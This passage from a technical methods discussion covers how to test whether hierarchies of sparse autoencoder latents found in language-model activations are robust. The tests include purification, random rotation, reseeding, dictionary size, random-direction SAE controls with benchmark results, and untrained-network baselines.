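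| Probability that a candidate is pure | At least two pure | At least three pure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 31% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.4% |

Purification is the most direct test of the pure-children requirement, and a choice of indicators clearly fails it if few or no groups survive. If only one candidate in ten is pure, purification removes nearly the whole hierarchy.

A large number of survivors can also be misleading, for instance because near-copies of one SAE latent pass as pure children. The analyst should check how strongly the survivors correlate and what they respond to, and repeat the rank tests on documents not used to select them.

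### Changing the axes, the seed and the dictionary

Any list of indicators is partly arbitrary, so it is worth checking how much the result depends on the arbitrary parts. These checks concern separateness.

The simplest test is to rotate the residual stream at random and repeat the analysis. A graph over single coordinates or blocks of coordinates will usually change. If the graph changes, the original depended on the choice of axes. For an SAE, the analyst would train a new SAE on the rotated activations. The new SAE can learn the same features in their rotated directions, so a different graph would point to unstable training.

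Retraining with another seed tests this more directly. Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of latents recur. If latents recur independently at that rate, all four members of a group would reappear only about 3% of the time, so matching graphs latent by latent would leave little to compare.

Comparing the latent variables inferred from different SAE training runs would be a better test. Kong and colleagues' 2023 method estimates the values of these variables, so the analyst can check how well the estimates from one run predict those from another on new documents. Two SAEs might split "punctuation" into different smaller features and still lead to the same higher-level variable. If the higher-level variables from different runs don't predict each other, the hierarchy is specific to a particular training run.

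Dictionary size should be tested in the same way. A larger SAE may add lower levels or split an indicator, but it shouldn't move "cat" from the "animal" branch to another. Meherab and colleagues call their graphs stable across seeds and report that the Causal Fidelity Score varies little from seed to seed. But two graphs can have the same score and share no links, so the comparison has to include the links too.

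### Random directions and untrained networks

A random control can show how much of an apparent success comes from the size of the dictionary or the method of analysis. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. One version fixes the directions that write to the reconstruction at random values. Another does the same to the encoder's directions, which determine when each latent responds. A third lets the writing directions move, but keeps their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or higher.

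| BatchTopK SAE with 160 active latents | Fully trained | Near random start | Fixed writing directions | Fixed encoder directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 85% | 79% | 43% | 48% |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact and sparing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The latents of the version that stayed near its random start were also almost as easy to describe in words, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. An analyst who saw only that version's editing score and descriptions might have concluded that it had found the model's concepts.

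Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a direction confined in this way has practically no chance of reaching an arbitrary feature, but it can still get much closer to one than a random direction typically would. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, while a random vector in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with the feature. "Near random" therefore understates how much this version could learn, and the fixed versions are the cleaner control. Fixing the directions clearly hurt editing in the table, though less than one might hope.

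Across all models and settings tested, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better on variance explained in all 30 comparisons, on concept detection in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30. Training therefore has an effect, but the benchmarks don't measure it precisely enough for a good score to validate a set of indicators.

To apply this control to a hierarchy, the analyst would put the random versions through the same rank tests and purification as the trained SAE. The control mainly tests the pure-children requirement. Random directions mix many features, so few groups should pass. If as many pass as with the trained SAE, the groups probably come from the selection rule, from mutual exclusion between latents, or from tests with too little data.

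Running the analysis on a transformer with random weights helps test whether the hierarchy reflects what the model learned in training. Korznikov and colleagues cite work in which SAEs found features even in such networks. An untrained network's activations still depend on the input tokens, which have their own structure. If the same hierarchy of topics appears with random weights and with trained ones, the indicators may still be good measurements of the text, but the hierarchy would be no evidence of how the trained model organises its concepts.
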